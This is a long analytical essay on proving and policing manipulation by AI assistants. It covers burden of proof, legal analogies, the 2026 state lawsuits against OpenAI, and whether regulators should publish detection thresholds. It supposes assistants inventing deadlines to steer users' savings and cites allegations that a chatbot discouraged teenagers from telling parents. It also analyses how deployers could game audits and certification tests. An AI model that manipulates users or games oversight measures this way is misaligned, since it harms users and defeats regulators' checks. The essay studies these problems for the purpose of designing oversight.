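Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. A party with the duty to produce evidence must put forward enough for a reasonable judge or jury to find in its favour, or it loses without further argument. A party with the duty to persuade loses if the judge or jury is still undecided after hearing everything. The standard of proof is how sure the judge or jury has to be. In most American civil cases, a claim only has to be more likely true than not. Some serious civil charges need "clear and convincing" evidence, which courts don't define as a percentage, but 75% can serve as an illustration.

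Under the more-likely-than-not standard, the deployer of the release with a 30% chance of manipulating users would win no matter who had the burden of proof. A regulator could not prove manipulation, and the deployer could prove that the release was harmless, because that is 70% likely. At the 75% standard, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side bears the burden loses. In general, if the standard is *s*, the outcome depends on who bears the burden whenever the chance of manipulation is between 1 − *s* and *s*. At a standard of 95%, that range is 5% to 95%, which covers nearly every case worth arguing about.

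Requiring deployers to prove that a release is at least 75% likely to be harmless has the same result as acting against any release with more than a 25% chance of manipulating users. That threshold minimizes expected harm when a miss does three times as much harm as a false accusation. A proposal to reverse the burden of proof is therefore incomplete until it says how likely harmlessness must be. Unlike a threshold alone, the burden also affects who has a reason to collect evidence.

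### A study that neither side can use

Suppose a randomised study of 600 users estimates that the invented assistant raises users' opinion of the riskier fund by 1 point out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to +3. The regulator has decided that drift of up to 2 points is tolerable. The accuser can't use the study to prove that there is any drift, because the interval includes zero, and the deployer can't use it to prove that the drift is tolerable, because the interval extends above 2. Whichever side has to prove its claim therefore loses.

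The burden of proof matters here because both sides face a demanding standard. If nothing else is known about the assistant, the study implies about an 84% chance that the drift is below 2 points. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the deployer would win the argument over whether the drift is tolerable, whichever side had the burden of proof.

More data would help, but might not end the dispute. If a sample of 6,000 users produced the same estimate, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6. The accuser could then prove that there is drift, and the deployer could prove that it is tolerable. The regulator has to decide in advance which claim counts, and should probably choose tolerability, because honest answers also cause some drift.

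The burden of proof also affects how large a study the deployer will want to run. If accusers have to prove drift, the deployer benefits from a small study. With 60 users, the margin of error is more than six points either way, and the deployer can truthfully announce that it found no significant drift. If the deployer has to prove that drift is below 2 points, a small study won't help it. Even if the assistant causes no drift, the study would need about 1,640 users to have a 90% chance of showing that drift is below the limit.

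### Arguments for burdening each side

One reason to put the burden of proof on the accuser is that a negative is hard to prove. No deployer can show that its assistant has never manipulated anybody. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 conversations and find no invented deadlines even to show that the assistant invents one in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. But some negatives can be proved, such as the claim that a difference is no more than small. Makers of generic medicines routinely show that the body absorbs their product in nearly the same way as the original, and "drift is below 2 points" is also a claim of this kind. The difficulty of proving a negative is therefore a better argument against vague charges than against ever putting the burden on the deployer.

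A rival can post an unsupported accusation in a minute, while a study with 1,640 participants paid $20 each costs the deployer about $33,000 before staff time. If such an accusation were enough to require a study, rivals could harass one another at little expense.

A third argument is that requiring people to prove their speech lawful deters lawful speech. The US Supreme Court relied on it in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), when it held that California could not require people claiming a tax exemption to prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court reasoned that a speaker who carries that burden will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Similarly, a deployer that had to prove every persuasive answer legitimate might avoid health and politics.

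American courts have not decided whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The question arose in a suit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly encouraged him to. In 2025 a federal judge declined to rule at an early stage that the replies were speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, settled the case in January 2026, as NDTV notes, so the court will not decide the question in that case.

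The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the deployer is that it holds the evidence. In a policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026) argues that digital manipulation depends on hiding attempts to steer people, and that a company should have to explain any sign of an unfair practice and disclose the relevant evidence. The deployer can also run experiments on its live product, which no outsider can do. Because it profits from the system, it can treat testing as a cost of doing business.

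Campaigners add that the existing arrangement has failed. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that European consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but that such design has spread while regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. This spread shows that enforcement has been weak, but understaffed regulators or small fines could also explain that weakness.

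The deployer's possession of the logs is a good reason to make it produce them. It is a weaker reason to make the deployer prove that its release is harmless, because most of its advantage disappears once the other side can read the logs. A duty to produce evidence also needs a consequence for ignoring it, such as counting missing logs as evidence of manipulation. Suppose that 60% of deployers with a manipulative release would lose or withhold the logs, compared with 15% of those with a harmless one. Missing logs would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise a 30% chance of manipulation to 63%.

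### Making the deployer explain

Under a middle course, the accuser must first produce a suspicious statistic, and the deployer must then explain it. US employment law has worked this way for decades.

An employer can break Title VII of the Civil Rights Act by using a hiring practice that excludes one group disproportionately, even without meaning to. The employee first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female ones, the ratio is 60%, which is low enough. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Even if it succeeds, the employee can still win by identifying an equally useful practice that excludes fewer people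 and that the employer refuses to adopt. (An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but an order cannot change the statute.)

Cases about intentional discrimination can use a weaker version, which the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). After the employee makes a basic case, the employer only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision. The employee still has to persuade the court that the real reason was discrimination.

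The choice between these versions would matter a great deal for manipulation. Among the 1,000 releases in the earlier example, the test raises alarms about 40 manipulative releases and 95 harmless ones. Suppose that every deployer of a harmless release can offer an explanation and 80% can prove it, for instance by showing that the drift came from accurate corrections. Suppose also that 90% of deployers of manipulative releases can offer an explanation, but only 20% can get a false one accepted as proved.

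| Rule | Manipulative releases found at fault | Harmless releases found at fault | Chance that a finding is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm alone is enough | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| After an alarm, the deployer must offer an explanation | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| After an alarm, the deployer must prove its explanation | 32 | 19 | 63% |
| Every deployer must prove its release harmless, alarm or not | 40 | 190 | 17% |

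If the deployer only has to offer an explanation, nearly every manipulative release escapes unless the accuser can disprove it. If the deployer has to prove the explanation, the regulator keeps most of the true findings and loses four-fifths of the false ones. The fourth rule does worst because it burdens 855 harmless releases that had raised no suspicion. A 63% chance of being right could support an order to correct the release, but it is far too low for a public accusation.

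The last step of the employment test also applies well here. An accuser could defeat a proved explanation by showing that the same reply would inform users just as well without the invented deadline.

Critics of the employment rule have long warned that employers will hire by quota to avoid statistical disparities. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor raised this concern in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988). A deployer could similarly train its assistant never to change anybody's mind. The statistic that triggers the duty to explain should therefore be one that honest answers rarely produce, such as a high rate of invented deadlines.

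### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency relied on a bad statistic to reverse the burden of proof when it looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Under the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, the agency took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, often by finding payslips that were several years old. If they could not, the agency could raise a debt based on the average.

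Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have concealed that amount each fortnight while on benefits. Anyone with irregular work would show a discrepancy like this whether or not they were honest, so for them the discrepancy has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

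The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021, the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

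Robodebt put the duty to explain on welfare recipients, who had few records and little money for lawyers, while the agency had the power to ask employers for the facts. A large deployer is in the opposite position, since it holds the logs and the regulator does not. A two-person company that builds its product on somebody else's model is closer to the welfare recipient. Robodebt also relied on an uninformative statistic, and a regulator could repeat that mistake by making a deployer of any size explain any drift in users' beliefs.

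### Whether statistics alone can establish fault

If a deployer has no explanation, the regulator may have only numbers. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether numbers alone are enough to prove a case. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the organisers could apparently sue any spectator and win, even one who had paid, which most people find unacceptable.

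Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that good evidence has to be causally connected to what the accused did. The headcount has no such connection to any one spectator. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed testing instead whether evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. A witness who saw someone climb the fence would probably have said something else if that person had bought a ticket, but the headcount would hardly change. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also argued that if courts punish people for belonging to a group with many offenders, an individual gains nothing by obeying the law.

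Frederick Schauer objected in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We trust witnesses because witnesses like them are usually right, and a court that prefers a fairly unreliable witness to a very reliable statistic will make more mistakes.

Most of the disagreement disappears if the accused is an AI system and the statistics describe its own behaviour. Fining a chatbot because 60% of companion chatbots use manipulative techniques would repeat the mistake in the rodeo case. But suppose reviewers check 5,000 random conversations with one assistant and find 100 invented deadlines. This evidence can support a finding against that assistant because it is sensitive (reviewers would have found almost none if the assistant did not invent deadlines) and causally connected to what the assistant did.

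The problem returns when individual users ask for compensation. Suppose 1,000 users moved their savings after seeing an invented deadline, and an experiment shows that 400 of them would have moved the money anyway. Each user has a 60% chance of having been influenced, so under a more-likely-than-not standard all 1,000 win. If 600 would have moved it anyway, each user's chance is 40% and nobody wins, even though the deadline influenced 400 of them. A court could instead award each user a share of the loss equal to that probability. The deployer would pay about the right total, but some of the money would go to users the deadline hadn't influenced. A regulator that fines the deployer for the practice doesn't have to work out which users it influenced.

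Statistics about replies also cannot show what the deployer knew. If the law requires proof of carelessness or intent, the regulator needs internal records, such as the date when the company's monitoring first reported the deadlines.

### Current rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI, and applies from December 9, 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. It keeps the duty to persuade on the injured person, who must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But it makes this easier in several ways:

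- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
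- If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely gets the benefit of a presumption.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The arrangement resembles the middle course, in which a plausible claim obliges the company to produce evidence and a stronger claim obliges it to persuade.

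The directive will help only some victims of manipulation. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A user who developed diagnosed depression could therefore sue, but the user who moved savings to meet an invented deadline could not. The preamble states that information is not a product, so companies will probably argue that a harmful reply is information rather than a defect in software.

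The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap by letting courts presume that a company's proven fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's next opportunity to change the burden of proof is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission asked during the Act's preparation for views on reversing the burden where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting information to prove wrongdoing. The main changes listed in A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) do not include a general reversal.

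The proposal would instead reduce what a regulator has to prove. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes a list of banned dark patterns that would count as unfair without evidence that they influence consumers. The list includes false claims about a product's availability and persistent requests to reconsider a decision. A regulator would only have to prove that a company used a listed technique, so the risk of false accusation would depend on how precisely the list describes each one.

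A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate large companies itself and require them to explain their algorithms. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* reports that any infringement the Commission found could not be disputed in later compensation cases over the same practice. Claimants would not have to prove the infringement again, but a mistaken finding would carry over into all those cases, so the Commission should demand stronger evidence than it would for a decision that courts could revisit. Such laws take about 17 months on average to negotiate, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply a year after entering into force, so it would probably apply from 2029.

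American law already requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, under a policy that the FTC formalised in 1984. The agency doesn't have to prove that the claim is false, only that the company lacked adequate support for it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it to be 53% accurate. A deployer that advertises "our assistant never manipulates you" would also need evidence. In its 2025 orders to chatbot companies, the FTC asked how they substantiate statements about safety and suitability for minors, according to Mondaq. However, the rule doesn't apply to companies that make no such claims.

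### The evidence in the state lawsuits

The state lawsuits of 2026 mostly allege that companies misled people about safety and sold defective products, with manipulation as one complaint among several. Courts have not yet tested the allegations.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation, and alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week to launch before Google (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

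On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction ordering OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors, stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and stop developing new models without independent approval. The state argues that it only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). That standard may be sensible for switching off prompts that prolong a chat, but it is low for halting model development, which would do far more damage if the state turned out to be wrong.

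Some of Florida's evidence is unusually direct. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that, before the state sued, prosecutors reviewed the chat logs of the man accused of the April 2025 shootings at Florida State University. Complete logs provide context that an excerpt lacks, but one person's logs cannot show how ChatGPT treats other users, or that its replies changed what he did. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", as quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). Florida also cites research that teenagers who use ChatGPT more are lonelier, but loneliness could equally be the reason they use it more.

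In response to the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

Eight more states sued in their own courts on October 14. One of Arizona's allegations is that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Reviewers could easily test this by looking for both behaviors in a random sample of teenagers' conversations.

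Other evidence is second-hand. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) explains that Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged a child's suicide or gave fatal advice about drugs. Texas, which sued on October 23, cites the complaints of a dead teenager's parents and a shooting victim's widow, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. These complaints may well be true, but repeating one adds no new evidence. If a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 3 and four later lawsuits cite it, the combined ratio is still 3, though treating all five filings as independent would make it 243.

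The product has also changed. AsiaOne's report, from the Associated Press, notes that all the allegations in the eight suits may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The timing matters more for an order about the current product than for penalties over past conduct. The states answer that the current version may be no safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. OpenAI objects that some of the group's tests may have been run before parental controls were fully active. Repeating the tests with the controls confirmed to be on would be an easy way to settle that point.

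OpenAI also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Neither figure rules out rare, severe harm, because a small group could be spending hours a day in very different conversations. AsiaOne quotes a Common Sense Media researcher who doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

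Florida and Texas both seek up to $10,000 per violation. In a New Mexico case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations. Suppose a state counted the same number against ChatGPT, using a detector whose flags are right 42% of the time. Then 43,500 of the flagged conversations would be harmless, and OpenAI could owe $435 million for them.

Texas also wants a court-approved evaluator to clear every new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans, according to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*. This would reverse the burden of proof for every future model, including those nobody has accused of anything. OpenAI says it has worked with experts to improve ChatGPT's safeguards and wants standards for the whole industry. As of December 4, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described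 the eight states' claims as allegations.

Kentucky's case against Character.AI, which was still pending in October, shows why both sides should sometimes have to produce evidence. The quoted chats could come from distressed teenagers, adults who had asked for a cruel character, or investigators testing the product. Even an investigator's test is relevant to the charge that Character.AI lacks adequate safeguards, because a safeguard should have stopped those replies. But to prove that the product manipulates children, the state has to show that children received such replies without asking for them. NDTV reports that the filing alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age. Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety, and Google says it played no role in developing the products.

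Kentucky knows how it obtained the chats and should disclose that. Character.AI probably has the rest of each conversation, the character's instructions and whatever age the user gave. A court could order the company to produce them without deciding which side must prove its case.

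## Deciding how much of the threshold to publish

After choosing a threshold, a regulator has to decide how much to tell the companies it monitors. It could publish the limit, the measure it is based on, the detector's error rates, the test questions and the dates of its audits. All of this information helps honest companies comply, but some of it could also be used to fake compliance.

### What publication gives honest companies

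A company can't aim to stay under a limit it doesn't know. Suppose a regulator fines any deployer whose assistant invents deadlines in more than 1% of conversations about savings, but keeps the 1% figure secret. A deployer that measures a rate of 0.8% can't tell whether it is breaking the rule. It may make its assistant vaguer about money to be safe, which is the chilling effect described earlier.

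American courts can overturn a penalty if the agency that imposed it gave no fair notice of what it prohibited. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because their regulator had not warned them that a brief expletive or a moment of nudity could break its rules.

Outsiders also need to know how sure a regulator must be before it acts if they are to dispute how it has weighed false accusations against missed manipulation. A secret threshold makes unequal treatment hard to detect, too. An official could demand strong evidence against a friendly company but accept weak evidence against one that had criticized the regulator, and each company would hear only whether it had crossed the threshold.

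The main argument against publishing the threshold is that companies will adapt to it. They may reduce manipulation only to just below the limit, or improve the measured rate without changing how they treat users. Vendors adapted in this way when Chile banned the sale of hake for part of the year. According to a brief from the Cato Institute (2022), inspections reduced sales, but many vendors took the fish off display and sold it to customers who asked. An information campaign, which gave vendors no inspections to work around, reduced sales almost as much.

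### A public limit and a secret one

Suppose a regulator can measure perfectly what share of an assistant's conversations are manipulative. The deployer gains 100 for each percentage point of manipulative conversations up to 1.7%, and nothing for any above that.

With a public limit of 1% and a fine of 200, the deployer stops just below 1% and gains about 100. Going to 1.7% would earn it 170 but cost it 200 in fines.

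Now suppose the regulator draws the limit at random, with every value between 0.5% and 1.5% equally likely, and keeps it secret. Each extra percentage point within that range still earns the deployer 100, but it also adds 200 to the expected fine. The deployer therefore stops at 0.5%, where it gains 50 and can't be fined. On a million conversations a day, secrecy cuts the number of manipulative ones from 10,000 to 5,000.

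A smaller fine of 80 reverses the result. The deployer still stays under the public limit, because stopping just below 1% earns about 100 and going to 1.7% earns only 170 − 80 = 90. Under the secret limit, stopping at 0.5% earns 50 and going to 1.7% still earns 90, so the deployer manipulates as much as it can.

| Fine | Manipulation with a public limit of 1% | Manipulation with a secret limit |
|---|---|---|
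| 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 80 | Just below 1% | 1.7% |
| 200 | Just below 1% | 0.5% |

The public limit works if the fine is above 70, but the secret limit works only if the fine is above 120. When the fine is between 70 and 120, secrecy makes users worse off.

Even with a large fine, the regulator doesn't need secrecy to get this result. It could publish a limit of 0.5%, which would keep the deployer at 0.5% whenever the fine is above 120. If it worries about imposing the full fine on a system that its detector wrongly measures at 0.6%, it could instead publish a sliding scale that charges 2 for every hundredth of a percentage point above 0.5%, up to a maximum of 200. That system would then pay 20, and anyone could check the fine against the published scale. The expected fine at every level of manipulation is the same as under the secret limit, so a deployer that cares only about average profit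 would behave the same way.

### Hiding where the regulator looks

Secrecy is more useful when a regulator can't audit everything. Suppose people ask an assistant about ten subjects, the regulator can audit only two of them, and the deployer gains 10 from manipulating users in each subject. If the regulator announces which two it will audit, and the fine is more than 10, the deployer manipulates users only in the other eight.

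If the regulator picks the two subjects to audit at random and keeps them secret, each of the ten subjects has a 20% chance of an audit. A fine of 60 per subject then has an expected cost of 12, which exceeds the deployer's gain, so the deployer stops manipulating in all ten. But a fine of 40 has an expected cost of only 8, so the deployer manipulates in all ten.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyses police and speeding drivers in this way. If police are few or fines are low, announcing where the police are works better, because drivers will at least slow down there. If fines are high enough, hiding the police can slow drivers everywhere. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools, arguing that students who find learning difficult do better if they know exactly what the test will cover.

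*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows why police might announce a crackdown on an arbitrarily chosen group. In its example, half of 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police check at random, everyone has a 50% chance of escaping, so all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If the police instead announce that they will check only the 50 brown-eyed citizens, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes commit a crime, which halves the crime rate without extra police.

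The example depends on people being unable to change groups. A company that offers one assistant on many subjects might behave well only in the subject under audit, or even move its manipulation to other subjects. People who ask about their health would also learn from an announced crackdown on financial advice that nobody is protecting them for now.

But crackdowns can help a regulator learn how much its audits deter manipulation. Eeckhout and his co-authors studied announced speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003, using data on 6.5 million cars. Police rotated the checks between roads fairly mechanically, so differences in speeding showed the effect of the announcement. The benefit of a little more enforcement, in lives saved, was close to its cost. A regulator could choose subjects at random for announced audits and also sample conversations on the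 other subjects. The difference in manipulation would help it estimate the audits' deterrent effect, which Kaplow's rule for fines requires and regulators rarely know.

### When companies adapt to the measure

Computer scientists study this kind of gaming as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which an examiner publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and applicants change whatever the rule measures if acceptance is worth the money or effort to them. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school starts admitting pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

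An examiner who expects gaming can raise the threshold to allow for it. Suppose a place at the school is worth the price of 50 books, and the school wants families that owned at least 100 before they heard of the rule. It should require 150. Families that started with 100 will buy the other 50, but for families that started with fewer, the books they need would cost more than the place is worth. The rule selects the right families but makes some of them waste money on books.

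The same approach works for manipulation, with the same drawback. If deployers can easily lower their measured rate by 0.4 percentage points through cosmetic changes, a regulator that wants to catch true rates above 1% can publish a limit of 0.6%. Deployers with a true rate between 0.6% and 1% will then have to make such changes to meet the limit, even though the changes do nothing for users.

The best measure is one that a company can improve only by behaving better. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link it was meant to promote defeats the purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even with only a little gaming. A company could easily lower an AI system's count of emotional phrases without helping anybody, but it would be harder to lower the count of deadlines that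 contradict the funds' published terms without getting the system to invent fewer of them.

Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because a rule can leak, and outsiders can often infer it from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Schufa, a German credit-scoring company with a secret formula that volunteers tried to reconstruct by pooling their data.

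Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the examiner's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. This price can be negative, in which case secrecy helps, but it can also be large even when the guesses are good. Applicants tend to do just enough to pass, so many end up just within what they think the limit is. If the limit on manipulative conversations is 1%, but 30 deployers believe it is 1.1% and reduce their rates to 1.05%, all 30 fail, although most would have reduced them a little further if they had known the limit. In experiments with loan data, secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections to learn from. A small deployer that can't afford to hire former regulators would have the same disadvantage.

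Frequently changing a secret rule can lead to more mistakes than publishing each version. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider applicants who know only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. If applicants give each rule 90% as much weight as the one that replaced it, the examiner can make about ten times as many mistakes in the worst case as it would by publishing each rule. This is because the examiner doesn't know what applicants are reacting to, so it can't allow for their reactions.

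### Companies that apply for a certificate

A regulator or auditor might offer certificates to systems that pass a test for manipulation. A company that knows its system manipulates users may apply anyway, hoping to pass by chance.

Suppose a certificate is worth 50 million to a company and each attempt costs 1 million. Knowingly submitting a manipulative system is then profitable on average if its chance of passing is above 1/50, or 2%. A test that passes 5% of manipulative systems would give companies that do this an average profit of 1.5 million per attempt, so they would keep applying.

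*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example about drugs. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a drug it knows is useless loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless, even though the test is the same.

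The remedy uses e-values, this time as evidence that a system is harmless. If the system manipulates users, its e-value is at most 1 on average. A company with such a system therefore can't profit on average from seeking approval, provided its reward never exceeds the cost of the attempt multiplied by the e-value. If the attempt costs 1 million, an e-value of 10 might earn permission to sell in a market worth 10 million, and an e-value of 50 might earn the full certificate.

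Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to companies that collect evidence gradually and stop whenever they like. The regulator can promise rewards the first time the running e-value reaches certain levels, provided that the rewards, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the entry cost. If entry costs 1 million, for instance, the regulator could offer a limited licence worth 10 million at an e-value of 20 and an extension worth another 50 million at 100, because 10/20 + 50/100 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a manipulative system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever earning the licence and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever earning the extension, so the company's expected reward is at most the 1 million it paid.

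A test can be too strict. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, show that companies with worthless products stop applying once the test reaches a critical threshold. Anything stricter only keeps out good products that would earn too little to justify the trial. For cancer drugs with a lifetime revenue of about $5 billion, they put this threshold at an error rate between 10% and 20%, well above the usual 5%. Similarly, if a certificate is worth only 5 million to a small deployer and an attempt costs 1 million, the test can pass up to 20% of manipulative systems before submitting one becomes profitable.

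These calculations support publishing the test's error rates, because a company that knows its system manipulates users will not be deterred from applying if it overestimates its chance of passing. But the calculations assume that companies know whether their systems manipulate users. A company that sincerely but wrongly believes its assistant is harmless will apply even if manipulative systems rarely pass. If many companies are in that position, the regulator still has to choose the error rate by weighing the harm from missed manipulation against the harm from false accusations.

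### When accusers aim at the threshold

Rivals and political opponents can also learn from a published threshold how much evidence to assemble. If 100 complaints trigger an inquiry, a campaign group can ask 100 members to complain. If three biased answers are enough, an official can keep questioning a chatbot until it gives three. Hossain and colleagues mention a related problem in science, p-hacking, where researchers adjust their samples or report results selectively to reach statistical significance.

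Suppose a rival commissions a study that would detect manipulation 80% of the time if it existed and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it didn't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the chance of manipulation from 5% to about 46%. But if the rival ran 20 independent studies of this kind and published only a positive one, that result is very weak evidence, because a harmless system would produce at least one positive result 64% of the time and a manipulative system almost always would. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, and the chance of manipulation rises only to about 8%.

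Keeping the threshold secret would not solve this, since accusers can learn from earlier cases how much evidence was enough. The regulator can instead require accusers to register studies before running them and to report all the results. It can then average the studies' e-values, which gives another valid e-value. If one study has an e-value of 20 and 19 others have e-values close to zero, the average is about 1, which is no evidence of manipulation.

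The regulator can also use outside accusations only to decide which systems to investigate, and base any sanction on a random sample of conversations that it collects itself. A rival that knows the threshold for a fine then gains little, because it can't choose which conversations are in the sample.

### Cash deposits and tax audits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The limit is public, so people who want to avoid a report can make several deposits of, say, $9,900. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime even if the money was earned legally.

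Internal Revenue Service (IRS) investigators began seizing money based on suspicious deposit patterns. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the agency's official watchdog, found that the government had taken $17.1 million in 231 cases where the money came from legal sources. Agents usually interviewed the owners only after the seizure. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the watchdog found no evidence that anyone had considered it. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) reported that only 9.4% of the investigations the watchdog reviewed involved illegal activity or illegal sources of money.

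Some people stay below a threshold for innocent reasons. One Michigan grocer banked his takings before they reached $10,000 because his insurance covered no more cash than that. Others may have broken the law by keeping their deposits small so that the bank wouldn't report them, but had no other crime to hide. The law was meant to catch money launderers and tax evaders, but investigators had started punishing people for avoiding the report instead.

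In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring except in unusual cases. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. Guidance from the Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN (2025), and the banking regulators now states that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to report suspicious activity. The bank must have some reason to suspect an attempt to avoid reporting.

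A manipulation regulator that publishes a limit of 1% should expect many systems to score 0.9%. Some deployers will have gamed the measure and others will have done what the regulator asked, so a score just below the limit might justify reading a sample of conversations, but it shouldn't count as an offence.

Tax law, by contrast, is public, but the IRS keeps secret the formula it uses to score returns for possible audit. Federal law lets the agency withhold its selection standards if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The agency does sometimes announce which sections of the tax code it is targeting, according to *Ambiguity and Enforcement*, a study of announced and unannounced monitoring.

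This secrecy is easier to defend than a secret limit on manipulation would be, because the formula determines only whom the IRS examines. The agency can collect more tax only under published law, and the taxpayer can appeal. But secret selection can treat people unfairly for years before anyone notices. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, using confidential tax data, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't collect data on race, so the disparity was an unintended result of how it chose returns, and taxpayers could not have discovered it from their own audits.

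### Compromises that outsiders can check

A regulator can publish part of its method and hide the rest. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Design | What stays hidden | What a court can check | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
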